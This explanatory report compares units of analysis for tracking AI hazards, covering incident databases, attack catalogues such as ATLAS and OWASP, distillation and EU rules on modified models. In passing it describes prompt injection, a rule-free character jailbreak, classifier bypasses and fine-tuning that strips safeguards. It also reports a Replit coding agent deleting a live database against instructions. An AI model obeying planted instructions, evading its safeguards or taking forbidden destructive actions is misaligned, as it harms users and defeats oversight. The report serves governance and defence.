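# Choosing the unit of analysis for tracking AI hazards: technique, model, capability or application

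## What a tracking scheme counts, and the terms it needs

Governments, companies and research groups keep records of the ways AI can cause harm, and some attach legal duties to what they record. The designers of a record must decide what each entry stands for, which could be an attack method, a trained model, an ability, a use, an event or a company. Social scientists call this the unit of analysis. In a study of education, the unit might be the pupil, the class or the school, and a finding about classes need not hold for pupils. Legislators face the same choice, because a rule has to apply to a particular kind of thing.

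The unit of analysis can differ from the material the record-keeper examines. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news articles, but each entry is meant to represent one event. Software groups the articles by event, and it can make mistakes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that are published further apart can end up in separate entries.

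Five kinds of scheme are common. A risk register lists things that might go wrong, usually with an owner and a plan for each. An incident database collects things that have gone wrong, mostly from press reports. Export controls restrict which goods and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. Compute-based rules attach duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Use-based rules attach duties to what people do with a system, such as sorting job applications.

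### Unit, trigger, duty-holder and remedy

People who argue about AI rules often use one word, such as "model", for four parts of a rule. The unit tracked is the kind of thing that each entry represents or each application of the rule covers. The trigger is the condition that brings a case within scope. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must then act, and the remedy is what they must do, such as file a report, run a test or withdraw a product.

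Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, illustrates all four. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, its interim definition covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (its training compute). The unit was the model and the trigger was its training compute. The duty fell on any company that was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to, and the remedy was a report to the federal government.

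California's legislature later changed the trigger in its bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but kept the model as the unit. The May 2024 version defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* one likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The final version covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The May version would have covered highly capable models that needed little compute, while the final version would have excluded models that needed a great deal of it once compute became cheap.

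An event can also serve as a trigger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" triggers a report due within two, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act's unit is still the high-risk AI system, and the incident only triggers the duty to report. In an incident database, the incident is itself the unit, which is one reason lawyers and database editors can misunderstand each other when they use the word "incident".

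### Seven terms

A hazard is a circumstance involving AI that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, a hospital installs dosing software that misreads one brand of label, but has not yet used that brand. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, as when the hospital switches to that brand and a patient receives ten times the right dose. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses this distinction between potential and actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, so a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time would be an incident under its definition and a hazard under the OECD's. Legal definitions differ again.

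"Hazard" also has an older meaning in product safety. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) takes it from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, where a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk depends on how probable and severe the harm is. Under that definition, the faulty software is the hazard. The OECD's definition covers an event or a state of affairs, such as the software being installed in a hospital that might change its labels. A register using the Guide 51 definition could have one entry for the software, while one using the OECD's could have an entry for every hospital that installed it.

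A technique is a repeatable method that people can use on or with many models. One example is asking a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, which has worked on several companies' products. Training methods are also techniques.

For "model", Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They settled on trained parameters together with their architecture, which is to say the numbers that training produces plus the specification for running them. Llama 3.3, which Meta published for anyone to download, is a model. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. ChatGPT is a system, because OpenAI has put a chat window, stored instructions and filters around its models. (The exact line between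 the two remains in dispute.)

A capability is something a model or system can do under stated conditions, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a web server within an hour, given the source code. The conditions are part of the definition because the same model may fail without the source code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition how competently the model or system performs the task. An application is the use of a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting, as when a bank screens loan applicants with a language model. One system can have hundreds of applications, and a capability can exist before anyone has found an application for it.

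### One fraud, counted seven ways

An invented case shows how far the counts can differ. A developer publishes an open-weight speech model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. A small firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on recordings of telephone calls. The firm then builds it into a customer-service product that answers a company's callers in a voice copied from one of that company's employees. Fraudsters open an account, upload short clips of 40 private people taken from social media, and use the product to phone those people's relatives and ask for money. Of the 40 people, 24 live in one country, 11 in a second and five in a third.

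| Unit | What one entry stands for | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | An attack method: deceiving a relative with a copied voice | 1 |
| Model | A distinct set of trained weights: the published model, the fine-tuned model | 2 |
| Capability | Producing speech that relatives take for a particular person's, from a short clip | 1 |
| Application | A purpose for which the firm offers its product: answering customers by telephone | 1 |
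| Incident, by episode | One continuous campaign | 1 |
| Incident, by country | The campaign within one country | 3 |
| Incident, by person | One person whose voice the fraudsters imitated | 40 |

Some of the counts of one in this table depend on what the catalogue includes. Fine-tuning is also a technique, so a catalogue that covered training methods as well as attacks would count two techniques. The table counts one application because it includes only the purposes that the firm intends, and counting every purpose people use the product for would give two. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, sort incidents by whether the harm arose from the provider's intended purpose or from misuse, so the fraud would count as misuse of the one application.

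The spread from one to 40 incidents comes from counting rules that people use or have proposed. Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from three public databases into 9,001 incidents. They count one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, together with any lawsuits and investigations that follow. Their instructions count the same harm by different actors separately, so the voice fraud is one incident if a single gang ran it and three if three unconnected gangs did. Reporters may not know which for months. In doubtful cases the instructions favour separate entries, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate whereas a wrong merge "erases an incident". That is sensible for a study that must not lose cases, but it inflates totals.

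Separate national records would also produce a count of three. Under the AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national authorities, so if one gang had victims in three countries, each country's authority would open its own file.

The count of 40 treats each person's harm as a separate event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could file one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. An earlier proposal from the same database, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), would keep both numbers. The first case becomes the incident, and later cases with the same causes, similar harms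 and the same system become numbered "variants" of it. The voice fraud would be one incident with 39 variants. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed variants because editors cannot investigate and classify every repetition by hand.

The choice of rule matters most when somebody infers a trend from the totals. Suppose the same gang imitates 20 people in four countries the next year. The count by episode stays at one, the count by country rises from three to four, and the count by person falls from 40 to 20. None of these counts measures the risk to an individual. If customers uploaded 10,000 voices to the product in the first year and 2,500 in the second, the share that fraudsters misused rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, so the risk per voice doubled while the number of victims fell.

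Mengesha and colleagues build their method around this problem. They argue that raw incident counts mix together how readily people report harm, how widely AI systems are used, and how often each use does damage. They ask analysts to define the harm before counting it, using a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For the fraud, the question might be "Among people whose voices customers uploaded, how many did fraudsters imitate per year?"

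In their own test case, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a user in the United States sought support. For 2024 they found two entries, representing two harms. For 2025 they found 12, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Most of the jump probably comes from three composite entries, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so much of it may reflect what a company chose to publish that year.

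### Four questions for any unit

No single count is correct, so the choice of unit should depend on what each one lets people do. Four questions help compare them.

1. Can two observers agree that they are looking at the same one?
2. Can anyone observe it before harm occurs?
3. How closely does it follow harm?
4. Is there someone whom a regulator can make act on it?

Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the same incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over three runs, kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 on who had provided the AI system, but only between 0.66 and 0.84 on who had deployed it, meaning put it to use. Both labellers were Anthropic models and may share mistakes, although a human coder agreed with the larger one at 0.92 across all the labels on 100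 incidents. Even from identical articles, it is harder to settle who was using a system than who made it. Anyone who has two sets of model weights can compare the files to tell whether they are the same, but two accounts of a "voice-cloning scam" may or may not describe the same technique, depending on how finely the reader distinguishes techniques.

The units differ more in when they can be measured. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, uses the term "determination time" for the moment when a quantity can first be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only after training and count the people who depend on it only after release. An obligation about how to select training data is of little use if the developer learns only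 after the product is on sale that it applies. Incidents come last, though a near miss can give warning of the next one.

Features that can be observed early tend to be poor guides to harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, and each added layer makes it easier for a definition to drift from its purpose. For instance, better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time. The speech model in the invented fraud would very probably have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Testing it for convincing imitation would have revealed the danger before the first call, as would examining the product, which copied any voice that a customer uploaded. An application, however, can be both visible early and close to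 harm, provided that somebody thinks to ask about misuse.

The remaining question is who can act. Even a clearly named duty-holder may be out of reach if companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI where this led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies stayed silent and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt. In the voice fraud, nobody owns the technique, and the developer of the published model cannot recall copies from other people's machines. The gang counts as a deployer in the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, since a scam for money is not personal use, but it will ignore any reporting duty, and until the police identify its members the entry for "deployer" would be "unknown". The small firm can close the account and demand proof that each voice's owner consents. An entry for the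 fine-tuned model or the product lets an official find the firm before the first call. An entry for the incident does so only afterwards, and an entry for the technique identifies no one in particular.

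## Tracking by technique: catalogues of attack and failure methods

Security specialists have built their best-known catalogues of AI attacks around techniques, although an entry for a technique does not identify anyone. They adopted this approach from ordinary computer security, where defenders rarely know who will attack next but can learn how attackers tend to work. If the same trick works on ten companies' chatbots, all ten companies can learn about it from a single entry.

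### Four catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the most developed of these catalogues, ATLAS. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, ATLAS consists of tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. Mitigations are defences, and case studies describe attacks as sequences of techniques. Each technique has one entry, whichever models it works on.

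When ATLAS launched in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems (MITRE, 2021). Outsiders can propose entries. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, for helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Each technique has a name, a description, the tactics it serves and, since September 2025, a maturity level. The three levels, defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), are "feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" for one that has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" for one that a real attacker has used in an incident.

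Contributors submit two kinds of entry to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. AVID's documentation defines a "vulnerability" as high-level evidence of a way in which AI fails, and a "report" as one example of a vulnerability. For example, the vulnerability AVID-2022-V001 is gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and two reports measure that bias in different contexts with different datasets. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report on a model that rated the mood of a neutral sentence differently depending on which country it mentioned. The report's fields are an identifier, a description, details, references, a risk domain with subcategories, and the stage of development at which the problem arises.

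AVID's *Base Classes* allow an entry to concern a model, a dataset or a whole system. Its example vulnerability names one model, so the same bias in another model would presumably need another entry. This makes AVID somewhat less compact than ATLAS, but its entries can be checked. AVID has grown slowly. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, none dated later than 2023, and ten reports.

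The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of ten risks instead of a database. In August 2026 it released a new edition of its list for language-model applications, with contributions from hundreds of security specialists. Each entry explains a risk, sketches attack scenarios and recommends defences, and an appendix links the entries to other catalogues, including ATLAS. According to SC Media, the top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend, is a method of attack. But sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, is a design mistake.

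In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the list's ten categories and gives a named incident for six of them. Under "rogue agents", it cites a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a customer's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

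*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) connects events to methods. One record can stand for an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct software flaw. Its creators collected 602 candidates from 17 types of source and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record has a supporting quotation and fields for the kind of system, how independently it acted, what set the event off, who or what caused the harm, and whether anyone was actually harmed. One curator assigned the labels and a second person reviewed them. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review does not show whether two people working separately would agree. The creators work for a company that sells security products for agents.

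Kumar and colleagues then linked the records to OWASP's ten agent categories. They assigned at least one category to each of the 451 records within the list's scope and more than one to 350 of them, for an average of 2.14 categories per record. The 36 records outside that scope mostly concern failures of perception or planning in machines that do not use generative AI.

### One entry for every exposed model

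The main advantage of a technique entry is that it can apply to several kinds of attack and more than one system. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Its researchers mapped the patterns they saw onto ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defence against a chokepoint can interrupt several kinds of attack at once and can also help users of other agents.

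Techniques can also be identified early, because a researcher can show that a method works before any criminal uses it. ATLAS has a "feasible" level for such cases, while an incident database would have nothing to record yet.

A list of mechanisms can also show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in material that an agent reads. The registry has 92 records in which nobody attacked the system, and in 87 of them somebody suffered real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database by mistake. ATLAS has a similar gap because MITRE organised it around what attackers want. The Replit deletion had no attacker, so it has no obvious place in ATLAS, though it does have one in OWASP's agent list.

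### Severity depends on the target

Suppose two firms use the same language model. One uses it in a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and can only display text. The other has connected it to staff email. A hidden instruction that fools the model might produce a silly reply at the first firm and send the payroll file to a stranger at the second. The technique and the model are the same in both cases, so a single severity score for either one could not fit both firms.

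OWASP's contributors face this problem within single entries. Their 2026 list has an entry for the exposure of hidden context, which is instructions and other material that a model reads but its user does not see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list, reports that this entry's severity ranges from informational to critical.

Evidence that a method works is also poor evidence that it has hurt anyone. In the Agent Incident Registry, only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations or responsible disclosure by researchers involved real harm. Of the other 202 records, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading such shares as failure rates, since the registry contains only what people chose to publish. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336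 records in their main sample, and removing them raises the share involving real harm from 24% to 31%.

Expert opinion and incident counts can differ widely, as they did in OWASP's 2026 list. Its editors gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to 6,639 classifiable incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count.

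According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP says few clean cases of prompt injection reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent it. That may be right, but practitioners may also overrate a famous danger, or the people who file incidents may record a successful injection under its result, such as a data leak. The Agent Incident Registry averages 2.14 categories per record, which suggests that the last problem is common, because a scheme that allowed only one label per event would drop more than half of the labels.

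### Nobody owns a method

A regulator who wants to act on a technique entry therefore has to identify the duty-holder separately, and the recommended defences are the best guide. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving the model fewer tools and narrower permissions, which the company that builds the application can do. Keeping poisoned material out of training data is mostly the model developer's job.

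A legislator could turn such advice into law, for example by requiring any bank that lets a language model move customers' money to cap the amount per transaction. The rule's content would come from a technique catalogue, but its unit of analysis would be the application, and the bank would have to comply. An official could apply it without deciding whether a loss came from prompt injection, a hallucination or a software bug.

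### How the lists age

Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. For example, a registry from 2015 might have categories for image recognition, speech recognition, recommendation and "other". A chatbot that invents a court ruling and an agent that deletes files would both fall under "other". If the share of "other" rose from 5% to 70% in a decade, the increase would show little except that the categories were out of date.

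Its editors could add new categories, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable unless somebody relabelled the old records. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, because constant revision keeps categories meaningful but makes trends over time hard to measure.

New catalogues have the problem from the start. Kumar and colleagues sorted the triggers of their 487 events into eight broad families, and 113 (23%) went into "other", even though the registry was designed for agents and finished in September 2026.

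MITRE's ATLAS had 30 techniques at its launch and 66 in September 2025. That September, MITRE also renamed a technique about compromised plug-ins "AI Agent Tool Invocation", because agents had changed what the entry needed to describe. In 2026 OWASP's editors widened "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" and moved attacks that corrupt a model through fine-tuning into the entry on data poisoning. Someone comparing cases of "system prompt leakage" in 2025 with cases of "hidden context exposure" in 2026 could see a rise even if nothing had changed in the world. In November NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also published a draft revision of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

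MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly because more frequent updates help defenders, but they make trends even harder to measure. A better remedy is to keep records separate from their labels. AVID originally used a single taxonomy for all records but has since replaced it with a library of taxonomies. In the Agent Incident Registry, each record keeps a permanent identifier while its categories can change. Relabelling still has drawbacks. Software rules alone assigned the OWASP categories for 175 of the registry's 451 in-scope records, and nobody has independently checked how accurate those rules are.

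### Distillation, a technique that is usually lawful

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It is harder to track as a hazard than any attack because many developers use it routinely, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model.

A developer who owns the teacher can train the student on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for a word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's, training reduces −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 0.7, "nurse" 0.2 and "surgeon" 0.1. The student learns how plausible each word is, whereas a single written answer would show it only "doctor". An outside customer usually gets only the written answers and so needs many more of them, but the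 method still works.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is a standard technique, but the American complaint is about whose outputs the companies used and on what scale.

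Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anonymous remarks from interested parties cannot settle this. The best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without American outputs, which only its developer could do. If distillation explains little of the narrowing, restricting it would burden ordinary customers for a small gain.

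The existing catalogues handle distillation awkwardly. AVID's original taxonomy, as reproduced by Krawczyk and colleagues, has a category for "model theft". OWASP's list puts model cloning under "unbounded consumption", next to attacks that run up a company's computing bill, and its recommended defence is to limit how many requests one customer can make. Both categories describe a loss to the teacher model's owner, but neither records which company now has the ability or whether the student model kept any of the teacher's safeguards.

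Could a rule track distillation directly? Four possible triggers show the difficulty.

| Trigger | Who could observe it | What else it would cover | What the rule would really track |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on any model's outputs | The student's developer | A company shrinking its own model | The technique |
| A customer trains on outputs in breach of the provider's terms | The customer; the provider sees only the questions | A university group that overlooked the terms | A contract |
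| A customer requests more than a set number of answers | The provider | A busy customer-service line | An account |
| A new model performs nearly as well as the teacher | Anyone who can test both | A rival that caught up through its own research | A capability |

Only the first trigger tracks the technique, and it is unworkable. It would cover much ordinary engineering, and only the developer could observe a breach, which the developer would have a reason to hide. Even an honest developer could not be sure of complying, because text collected from the web now includes a lot of chatbot writing, most of it unlabelled.

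The trigger based on volume is easy to evade, although it looks more practical. A company that wants 20 million answers in a month to distil a model can spread its requests over 2,000 accounts, so that each asks for only about 330 a day. A customer-service line that handles 1,000 daily calls, with ten replies in each, asks for 10,000 a day. Any limit low enough to stop the distiller's accounts would stop the customer-service line first. A provider can do better by looking for accounts that share payment details or ask suspiciously similar questions, but it is then tracking the organisation behind the accounts.

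The American agencies also named organisations. Their advisory accuses companies of distillation and uses the company as the unit of analysis, which gives officials someone to investigate or sanction.

A rule could still use the model as its unit and record the technique as a field in each model's entry. A government could require the developer of every large model to state which other models' outputs it had deliberately trained on. A false statement would be an offence even if the distillation itself was not an offence. Such a rule would work best on companies that want to sell in the country that imposes it. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, and has no staff or customers there, could ignore it.

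## Tracking by model: what counts as one model

A register with one entry per model needs a rule for telling when two models are the same. Comparing the weight files settles only the simplest case, where they match exactly. A developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone can check a copy, but changing one weight out of billions changes the hash. People who want to run a model on a laptop often round its weights to save memory (quantisation). Few numbers in the rounded file match the original, yet the two versions give much the same answers. A company can also change a product's behaviour a great deal without changing the weights, by modifying the software around them.

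### New versions, fine-tunes and merges

Developers often keep training a model after release and sell the result under the old name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover models that can do a wide range of tasks, treat all such versions as one model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the long stage in which it acquires general abilities from a great deal of data. Everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

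Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to what counts as one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5. The Commission would count the two as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, and as separate models if Anthropic did a new run for Fable 5.1.

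Under the Commission's stricter draft of April 2025, a developer's own later changes could create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version applies the test for modifications only to other companies. Developers must still keep their documentation current and continue assessing the most serious risks for as long as the model is in use. But the final rule makes the register coarser, since two incidents six months apart could fall under one entry even if the model had learned to behave quite differently in between. Each entry therefore needs a dated list of versions.

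Fine-tuning by another firm is harder to classify. Some methods leave the original weights untouched and produce an adapter, a small file of additional weights loaded alongside them. If 100 firms each make an adapter for one published model, the register could list anywhere from one to 101 models, depending on how much a model must change to count as a new one.

Merging combines the weights of two related models, for instance by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. For models with 70 billion weights, that takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, which one modern AI chip can do in a fraction of a second. The merged model comes from two originals, so a register with a single field for "original model" cannot record both. The Commission lists merging, distillation and quantisation among the reasons it is hard to say where one model stops.

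### Where the model ends and the system begins

A regulator has to know which parts of a product are the model before asking whether the model has changed. Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, and they apply this definition to each part of a typical chatbot.

| Part of a chatbot | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training sets them |
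| Adapter | Yes | Training sets its numbers, which do nothing without the original weights |
| System prompt (stored instructions that the model reads before each conversation) | No | It is text that the model takes as input |
| Documents the chatbot looks up while answering | No | They are data, not trained numbers |
| Temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are) | No | The operator can change it at any time |
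| Filter that screens questions or answers | Sometimes | Some filters are trained and others follow written rules |

By this test, a company that rewrites its system prompt has changed the system but not the model. The test is clear, but a register of models based on it won't record some large changes in behaviour. For example, a new prompt can turn a polite tutor into a character who flatters users and never breaks role, without changing the model's entry.

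Two products can share a model but respond differently to the same request. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and described it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 has additional safeguards: separate AI classifiers screen for requests that concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company also planned a third version for approved biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

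So one set of weights would be behind three products, and one of those products, Fable 5, also relies on a second large model, Opus 4.8, and several classifiers. The classifiers are hard to place because Sun and colleagues accept that trained filters can count as part of a model but elsewhere call filters components of the system. They also treat several trained parts as one model only if the parts produce an answer together and cannot do so separately. A classifier can do its job alone, and so can Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 is a system containing several models. By the same rule, a "mixture of experts" is a single model. It also sends each piece of text to only some of its parts, but developers do not design those parts to work alone.

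A safety test can measure a model or the product built on it. When Anthropic ran cyberattack tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, the product made no progress. But someone who stole the weights, or found a reliable way past the classifiers, would have roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. A model register should therefore record how the underlying model performs without its safeguards, and a product register should record how it performs with them.

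A product can also change while its underlying model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on one model, on 12 June. After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Fable 5 came back under the same name with a retrained classifier, which blocks a newly reported bypass but also blocks more harmless coding requests. A request that worked on 11 June might have been refused in July, and an entry for the underlying model would not explain why.

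### What goes wrong when the line is unclear

Sun and colleagues predict that an unclear boundary will put some duties on the wrong company, make two companies do the same work, and leave other duties with nobody.

A criminal case in Shanghai shows how the wrong company could be blamed for a model's output. In September 2025, a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers, who have appealed, argued that the model could already write explicit text. The court concluded from their system prompts, safety settings and design that they had deliberately drawn such text out. The definitions of Sun and colleagues also support holding the app's developers responsible, because the changes the court relied on were all to the system. Without an agreed line between model and system, another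 court could as easily have blamed the model's developer, who had no say in the app's design.

Duplicated work is hard to document, but a hypothetical case shows how it could happen. Suppose a software vendor sells a bank a language model with filters and calls the whole package a "model", while the bank calls it a "system". Both may then document the same filters and pay for the same tests. AI companies add to the confusion by using the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers filters that belong to the product.

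In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, but at least part of the problem was in the model, because the data had already shaped its weights. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures and user controls, and did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model, but a different firm running the service could have complied with every instruction and still been unable to change the weights.

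Sun and colleagues do not think the exact boundary matters in itself, as long as an identifiable company bears each duty. They support a proposal that every provider should state in its documentation what it regards as its model. This would take little effort and would settle many arguments in advance. However, a developer might draw the boundary to exclude the riskiest component, so a regulator would need the power to reject the description.

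### When a modified model becomes a new one in law

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The Commission also treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). In practice, it tests whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

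Take a model with 70 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose a firm fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, going through them three times. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁷), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 170,000 times too few to make the firm a provider. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, a firm becomes a provider when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that firms adapting small models and firms adapting large ones face the same test.

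If a firm does not know how much compute the original model took to train and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. In the example, the substitute would be 3.3 × 10²², about 63 times lower than the true threshold. A firm that spent 10²³ operations would therefore count as a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original model's compute, so developers can spare such firms that status by publishing the figure.

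For most models, a firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the modified model does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold leaves out most fine-tuning, and the guidelines describe the rule as mainly for the future, when firms may use more compute on modifications. The rule looks like a weak test of danger today. Sun and colleagues point to evidence that light fine-tuning with very little compute can remove a model's safeguards. The firm in the example could use its 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train the model never to refuse a request and still be far below the threshold. The Commission calls the compute test only "indicative" and could in principle ask whether systemic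 risk had changed significantly, but its FAQ describes the test as if it were the whole rule.

The one-third threshold can also miss modifications that add up. If five firms in turn each add training worth a quarter of the original compute, the final model has had more training from them than from its developer, yet none of the five has passed a third. It is also unclear who modifies a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The customer supplies the data, but the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may determine who made the modification.

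Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for a change it did not make and may never hear about. If nobody updates the documentation, a customer could be relying on a description that no longer matches the model's biases and risks.

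### Who should answer for modifications

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the choices for the EU and the UK. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it (scaffolding). This definition covers changes that Sun and colleagues would assign to the system.

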